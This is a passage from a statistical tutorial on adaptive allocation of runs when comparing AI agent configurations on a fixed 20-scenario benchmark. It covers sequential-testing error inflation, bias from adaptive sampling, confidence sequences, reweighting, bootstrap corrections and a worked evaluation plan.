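Avoiding repeats makes sense for the other five, because a new item improves an estimate of the new-scenario score more than a repeat does, as Zouhar and colleagues also prove. But after A has run each scenario in a 20-scenario benchmark once, it has no new scenarios left.

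Methods designed for new items treat a configuration's score as final once it has answered every question. GittinsEval, for example, then sets the configuration's uncertainty to zero. But A's score from one sweep still has a standard deviation of 7.6 points.

Replay has the same weakness, because it treats the stored winner as the best configuration. If the stored table held one sweep each of A and B, and A's true lead were 3.3 points, A would be ahead in the table only 62% of the time. A method that found the stored winner in 95% of replays would then pick the better configuration only about 61% of the time. Srinivasan and Menzies had repeated sweeps for only four configurations, too few to estimate how much this matters for their agents.

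The rules can still be used if a whole sweep counts as one evaluation. GittinsEval would then need a maximum number of sweeps per configuration and a realistic noise estimate. By default, it assumes every run has a 50% chance of success, which gives a 20-scenario sweep a standard deviation of 11.2 points.

The share of sweeps a team saves depends mainly on how many weak configurations it tests. Suppose a team plans ten sweeps per configuration but stops a configuration after three if its order relative to all the others is already clear. In the invented example, only C stops early, so the team runs 23 sweeps instead of 30, saving 23%. With 20 configurations, of which 18 are clear losers, it would run 74 instead of 200, saving 63%, about as much as Game Arena. The replays of translation ratings fit this pattern. With 15 models on average, the 1/rank rule removed about a third of the weighted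 ordering errors, compared with two thirds in simulated pass/fail data with 50 models and 500 items.

The savings do little to separate close leaders. In the translation replays, the average p-value for neighbouring models was 0.47 with equal allocation and 0.45 with the 1/rank rule. Zouhar and colleagues also tried a rule that targeted neighbouring models that were hard to tell apart. It lowered the average p-value to 0.41 but produced worse rankings than equal allocation, partly because pairs that looked different by luck got no further ratings. In the plan above, even after A and B had both completed their ten sweeps, the difference between them would have a standard error of 3.5 points, slightly more than the 3.3-point gap.

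## What adaptive allocation does to error rates, and how to correct it

Ordinary tests and intervals assume that the results don't influence the number of runs. After ten sweeps each, the gap between A and B can still be smaller than its standard error. A team may then want to add a few sweeps, test again and stop as soon as the difference is significant, but this violates the assumption.

### Testing after every batch

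Suppose A and B are equally good. One test at the 5% level declares a false difference 5% of the time, and every further test adds another chance of error. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, gives the probability of at least one false difference when a test follows each equal batch of data:

| Number of tests | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
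| Chance of a false difference | 5% | 8% | 14% | 19% | 25% | 37% |

Five independent tests would give a false positive rate of 23%. The actual rate is lower because each test reuses the earlier data. With no limit on the number of tests, a significant difference is certain to appear eventually, even if the agents are equally good.

Early differences often fade. *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* (Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner, 2023) describes a simulated trial of two equally good treatments. With 143 participants per group, one group had 45 successes and the other 29, a significant difference (p = 0.042). At the end of the trial the difference was still 16 successes, but with many more participants it was no longer significant (p = 0.212).

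The problem is worse on a leaderboard, where a comparison between any two models can produce an error. In *Rank Confidence Sequences*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) simulated six equally accurate models answering 2,000 questions and computed rank sets from paired tests with Holm's correction. With a single check, the rank sets contained an error in 3% to 4% of simulations. With 200 checks as the answers came in, at least one check was wrong in 30% to 51% of simulations, depending on the test.

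Stopping as soon as a gap is significant also exaggerates real differences. A's lead over B must reach 12.7 points to be significant after three sweeps each, and 6.9 points after ten. If the true lead is 3.3 points, a team that stops within ten sweeps because A's lead is significant will report a lead of at least 6.9 points, more than twice the true value.

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, give an extreme example, in which the experimenter stops at the first success. If an agent passes a scenario with probability p, its observed pass rate then averages

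p × ln(1/p) / (1 − p).

For p = 50% this is 69%. Half of these experiments end after one run with a perfect score, so no later failure can lower it.

### Why unlucky configurations stay unlucky

Adaptive allocation also distorts the averages themselves. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, work through a case with only three runs. Two configurations get one run each, and the third run goes to whichever did better, or to the first configuration if they tie. Suppose both have a true success rate of 50%. The first configuration's average then depends on how it starts:

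- It passes its first run (probability 1/2). It always gets the third run, and its average is 75% in expectation.
- Both configurations fail (probability 1/4). The first gets the third run, and its average is 25% in expectation.
- It fails and the other passes (probability 1/4). It gets no more runs, and its average stays at 0%.

Overall, its average score is 43.75%, which is 6.25 points too low, and the same is true of the second configuration. This happens because an unlucky score can keep a configuration from getting the further runs that would dilute it, as they do a lucky score. Nie and colleagues prove that such rules make every configuration's average too low in expectation, provided that a better score never makes further runs less likely and a configuration's results don't affect which other configuration runs when it doesn't.

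Shin and colleagues give a formula for the bias:

bias = −Cov(average score, number of runs) / (expected number of runs).

In the three-run case, the first configuration has 1.75 runs on average and the covariance is 0.109, which gives −0.0625 as before.

More runs reduce the bias, but it can still matter in a close comparison. Suppose A and B are equally good, both get three pilot sweeps, and only the leader gets seven more. On average, the leader's pilot score is 2.6 points too high and the other's is 2.6 points too low. Including the new sweeps reduces the leader's average error to 0.8 points, while the other's stays at 2.6. The leader therefore appears 3.3 points better on average, which is also A's observed lead in the example.

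Each configuration's score is too low on average here, but the leader's score is too high because the leader is whichever configuration had the luckier pilot. Shin and colleagues show that giving more runs to promising configurations biases averages downward, while stopping on a good result and choosing the winner both bias them upward. For one best-arm method, lil'UCB, they prove that the reported winner's average is always too high.

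### What an ordinary bootstrap leaves out

An ordinary bootstrap redraws each configuration's runs but keeps the number of runs fixed, even though in a real repetition B might have led after the pilot and received the seven extra sweeps. The resampled gaps also centre on the observed gap, so in the example above the pilot's leader would come out 3.3 points ahead of an equally good rival on average.

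The bootstrap doesn't account for the stopping rule either. If the team stops as soon as A is significantly ahead, A will lead in about 97.5% or more of the resamples, whether the team tested once or ten times. Drawing more resamples doesn't help, because none of them repeats the decisions that determined which data the team collected.

### Deciding the extra runs once

The simplest remedy is to decide the number of extra runs once, after the pilot, and give A and B the same number. That number can depend on the budget and on how noisy the results are, but not on the gap between A and B. The team then tests A against B only at the end, so it can't stop early if one turns out to be far ahead.

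If the team tests after the pilot and adds runs only when the result isn't significant, it is testing twice. With equal batches, this raises the false-positive rate to 8%. *Two-Stage Design with Sample Size Re-estimation Using gsDesign* (2026) shows how to plan such a test. Its example trial, with an overall one-sided level of 2.5%, stops halfway for success only if the p-value is below 0.0026. It can also stop there if the results are discouraging.

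Dropping C needs less caution. Ciolino and colleagues point out that stopping a trial only because success looks unlikely does not raise the false-positive rate. Similarly, dropping C can't lead the team to declare C the winner by mistake. But the team may lose a good configuration after an unlucky start, and the dropped configuration's score may be too low. If the team wants to report that C is worse than the others, that claim needs its own test.

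### Stricter thresholds for planned tests

A team that wants to test several times can use *group-sequential* thresholds, which make each test stricter so that the overall false-positive rate stays at 5%. Pocock's version uses the same p-value threshold for every test, 0.0158 if there are five tests and 0.0106 if there are ten. In his example, a lymphoma trial analysed five times, 53% of patients had responded to one treatment and 34% to the other by the last analysis. The p-value was below 0.05 but above 0.0158, so the result was inconclusive.

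The O'Brien–Fleming version is very strict at first and relaxes later. *On Bayesian Sequential Clinical Trial Designs* (2021) gives its threshold at test j of K as

c × √(K/j) standard errors,

where c is about 2.04 for five tests. The table applies both versions to A and B, with up to 20 sweeps of each and a test after every four. Each entry is the gap in points that would count as significant. The last column uses a method explained below.

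| Sweeps of each | No correction | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming | Confidence sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 11.0 | 13.5 | 25.5 | 18.7 |
| 8 | 7.7 | 9.5 | 12.8 | 12.3 |
| 12 | 6.3 | 7.8 | 8.5 | 9.9 |
| 16 | 5.5 | 6.7 | 6.4 | 8.5 |
| 20 | 4.9 | 6.0 | 5.1 | 7.6 |

O'Brien–Fleming barely raises the gap required after all 20 sweeps, but it permits an early stop only when the gap is very large. *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing* reports that, in simulations with one early test, O'Brien–Fleming raised the maximum sample size from 500 per group to between 502 and 519. Pocock's version makes early stopping easier but requires a larger gap at the end.

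Both versions require the team to fix the number of tests in advance and space them evenly. If the schedule may change, the team can use an *alpha-spending function*, which specifies how much of the 5% error allowance it may use by the time a given share of the data has been collected.

### Confidence sequences

A *confidence sequence* is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, that all contain the true value at once with a chosen probability, such as 95%. A team can therefore check the interval after every sweep and stop for any reason. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) develops a general theory of these sequences.

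Waudby-Smith, Arbour and colleagues (2021), in *Time-uniform central limit theory, asymptotic confidence sequences, and anytime-valid causal inference*, give a version that needs only an average and a standard deviation. After t sweeps of each configuration, the interval for their difference is the observed gap plus and minus

σ × √[2(tρ² + 1)/(t²ρ²) × ln(√(tρ² + 1)/α)].

Here σ is the standard deviation of the difference in one sweep (11.2 points for A and B), and α is the error rate. The team chooses the constant ρ in advance to set the sample size at which the interval is tightest relative to an ordinary one. Even at that size, a 95% interval is 1.55 times as wide as an ordinary one, so matching its precision takes 2.4 times as many sweeps. The table's last column uses a ρ chosen for 20 sweeps.

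This formula is an approximation for large samples. Khosravi and Huo use an exact method based on betting. An imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and repeatedly bets a fixed share of their current money that A will outscore B. If A is no better than B, the gambler can't expect to gain, and the probability of ever reaching 20 units is at most 5%. Reaching 20 units is so unlikely in that case that it counts as evidence, at the 5% significance level, that A is better, however often the team checks. With pass/fail results and bets of half the money, the quickest way to reach 20 units is to win eight times in a row, which turns one unit into 1.5⁸ ≈ 25.6.

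Betting on whole sweeps would be slow for A and B. The method has to allow for one configuration beating the other by 100 points in a sweep, which limits the size of the bets. If A's true lead is 3.3 points, a gambler who stakes half their money each time would need about 200 sweeps to reach 20 units.

The method works better when many models answer many questions. In Khosravi and Huo's simulation of six tied models with 200 checks, it made an error in 1.6% of runs. It also stays valid when the evaluator drops models partway through. Using stored results from 395 models, Khosravi and Huo determined whether each model was in the top three on MMLU using 6.2% of the full evaluation. But halfway through MMLU, the method had confirmed only 50% of the true differences among the top twenty models, and it had confirmed none at the same point in ARC-Challenge, a science exam.

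*Anytime-Valid Model Evaluation with Selective Queries* (Kuang and Xia, 2026) also lets a dropped model return if its position becomes uncertain again. To find the top five of 15 models, this method needed 36% to 38% fewer answers than Khosravi and Huo's method with dropping. Kuang and Xia's method assumes that each question is a fresh random draw, so a team repeating a fixed benchmark would have to treat each sweep as one question.

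If runs stop once the interval is narrow enough, as in Pilditch's optstop, a chance gap between scores doesn't by itself end the evaluation. Some bias can remain because pass/fail intervals are narrower near 0% and 100%, so a lucky streak can end the runs early. A Bayesian posterior doesn't depend on the stopping rule, but its accuracy depends on the model, and adaptive runs can make a wrong model's errors much worse.

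### Reweighting the results

If chance decides which configuration runs next, the team can correct the averages with *inverse probability weighting*. The program divides each result by the probability that the rule would select that configuration at that step, then adds up these values for each configuration and divides by the total number of steps. If B has a 10% chance of running at a given step, a result from B at that step counts ten times. B's expected contribution is therefore 0.1 × 10 × its true success rate, which equals the true rate.

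Large weights make the estimate noisy. In simulations by Nie and colleagues with 8 to 40 samples, weighting removed the bias but gave 2.4 to 4 times the mean squared error of the biased averages. *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments* (Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues, 2019) reduces this noise by adding predictions for unobserved results and adjusting the weights so that no single term dominates the variance. The resulting test statistic approximately follows a normal distribution.

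Weighting doesn't work with successive halving, OCBA or LUCB, because these rules choose configurations deterministically. A configuration that the rule passes over had no chance of running at that step, and no weight can make up for the missing result. Zouhar and colleagues' rule selects models with probability proportional to 1/rank, so weighting works if the team records the probabilities at every step. PULSE, from Tolochinsky and colleagues, uses the same kind of correction for questions that it picks at random.

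Nie and colleagues suggest another correction, which estimates the true scores as those that best explain the results, given the configurations that the rule selected. It left 2% to 18% of the original bias, and its mean squared error was 40% to 99% of the plain averages' error. But to use it, a team has to add random noise to the allocation rule before collecting any data.

### Replaying the allocation rule

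A bootstrap can account for adaptive allocation if it repeats the team's decisions as well as the runs. Chen, Gao and Xiong (2021), in *Debiasing Samples from Online Learning Using Bootstrap*, describe the steps:

1. Build a simulator for each configuration from its observed results.
2. Run the whole experiment in the simulator with the original allocation rule, including every decision about which configuration runs next.
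3. Compare each configuration's average in the simulated experiment with the true value in the simulator.
4. Repeat many times, and subtract the average error from the real result.

One test used two options with true success rates of 30% and 60%. Each got ten trials, and the leader then got 80 more. The correction raised the weaker option's average from 28.2% to 29.6%. The method works for any allocation rule that a program can repeat, but it sometimes corrects too much. With Thompson sampling, which chooses options by drawing from their posteriors, the correction raised the weaker option's average from 26.9% to 31.4%.

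For the invented benchmark, the simulator should take its success rates from the shared prior, so that unanimous scenarios can vary. The team also has to decide which error to measure. When only the pilot's leader gets more sweeps, the bias is about 0.9 points downward for both A and B, so correcting both leaves the gap between them unchanged. To correct the apparent lead, the program should record how much the leader's lead differs from its true value in each replay.

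The simulator's success rates are also uncertain. Praharaj, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Bandit Simulation for Average Reward Inference*, account for this uncertainty in the interval and prove that its coverage is correct for large samples. Three pilot sweeps are not a large sample, so a replay is more useful for checking a plan than for settling a close result.

### A fresh batch that decides alone

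The cleanest remedy is to use the early runs only to choose the contenders, then rank them using only new runs. Choosing contenders this way doesn't bias the new runs, so ordinary confidence intervals apply. It also keeps lucky early runs from inflating the winner's score.

The more pilot runs the team leaves out, the less precise its estimate becomes. If A and B each have three pilot sweeps and eleven new ones, leaving out the pilot makes the standard error of their difference 13% larger. Including the pilot would do little harm in this example, because C was so far behind that luck hardly affected the choice of contenders. With 20 similar configurations, the top two would be chosen partly by luck, and their pilot scores would be too high.

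### Fair reruns

Extra runs have to go into the average, even if they lower it. If a team repeats B's three sweeps and keeps the better of the two averages, B's score rises by 2.7 points on average, which is most of A's lead. Repeating only failed scenarios and counting any later pass as a success is worse. On the existing data, counting a scenario as passed if any of its three runs passed would give both A and B a score of 80%.

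Some runs are invalid, for instance because the test machine crashed. The team should define such faults before seeing the scores, check passing runs as well as failing ones for them, and apply the same rule to every configuration. Otherwise it may look for reasons to discard a run only when the configuration it favours fails.

Private testing can bias a public leaderboard in the same way. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that, before releasing Llama 4, Meta tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes. A developer that tests many variants and publishes only the best score benefits from luck even if the variants are equally good. With 27 variants as noisy as A and three sweeps of each, the best score on the invented benchmark would be almost 9 points too high on average.

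### When the model changes between batches

Runs made weeks apart may not measure the same configuration, because a provider can change the model or how it serves it. Suppose A leads B after three runs each, and a change to the service then raises both true scores by 5 points. If the team runs only B seven more times, B's average rises by about 3.5 points, which erases A's lead if it was that small or smaller.

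The team should therefore alternate runs between the contenders and compare only runs from the same period. This cancels changes that affect both models equally. If the models come from different providers, a change may affect only one, but the comparison at least describes both services at the same time.

Comparing old and new scores is a weak check for such changes. With three old and three new sweeps of A, the difference has a standard error of 6.2 points, so the check has at least 80% power only for changes of about 17 points or more. Using dated model versions is better where the provider offers them. Pilditch, for example, lists the exact version of each model and the month of access.

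### A complete procedure for the example

The team in the invented example wants to know which configuration has the highest fixed-benchmark score. Before any runs, it writes down the following plan:

1. *Set the target.* A gap matters only if it is at least 10 points. The overall error rate is 5%, with 1% for the pilot and 4% for the final comparison.
2. *Run the pilot.* Each configuration gets three sweeps, in alternating order.
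3. *Drop clear losers.* The team drops a configuration if it is significantly behind another one at the 1% level, after a Bonferroni correction for three comparisons. This requires a gap of 2.94 standard errors.
4. *Set the size of the final batch once.* It should have 80% power to detect a 10-point gap, based on the noise in the pilot, with a cap of 15 sweeps per configuration.
5. *Run the final batch.* The remaining configurations alternate, and the team does not test or stop early.
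6. *Decide from the final batch alone.* The team names a winner if the 96% interval for the difference excludes zero, and otherwise declares a tie.

The pilot takes 180 runs. C is 4.7 standard errors behind A and 4.0 behind B, so the team drops it. A and B are only 0.5 standard errors apart, so both stay. The size of the final batch is

R = (2.05 + 0.84)² × 0.0125/0.10² = 10.5,

which rounds up to 11 sweeps of each. The 2.05 replaces the usual 1.96 because the error rate for this step is 4%. The batch takes 440 runs, for a total of 620, compared with 840 if all three configurations had 14 sweeps.

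If the noise in the final batch matches the pilot, the gap has a standard error of 3.4 points and the interval extends 6.9 points on each side. The team can therefore name a winner if the gap is more than 6.9 points. If the gap is less than 3.1 points, the whole interval lies between −10 and 10, so the team can say that neither configuration leads by as much as 10 points. If the gap is between 3.1 and 6.9 points, the order is unresolved and a lead of 10 points or more is still possible.

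Suppose A passes 137 of its 220 new runs and B passes 134. Their scores are 62.3% and 60.9%, and the interval for the difference runs from −5.6 to 8.3 points. The team declares a tie and can choose the cheaper configuration. It should not add sweeps until one wins, because that would bring back the repeated-testing problem. If a smaller gap later matters, the team can plan a new experiment with its own error rate.

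The result applies to these 20 scenarios. On new scenarios the difference would have a standard error of about 5.8 points, so the team could not rule out a 10-point lead there.

The team's report should include:

- the plan and the date when the team wrote it down, with any later changes
- every configuration it tested, including private variants and those it dropped
- the number of runs per scenario and configuration, including invalid or repeated runs and the reasons for them
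- the number of times it tested for a difference, and the threshold each time
- separate scores for the pilot and the final batch
- the interval for the difference between A and B, and whether it applies to the fixed benchmark or to new scenarios
- the exact model versions, scaffold, prompts and settings, and the dates of the runs
- the result of every single run, so that others can repeat the analysis.
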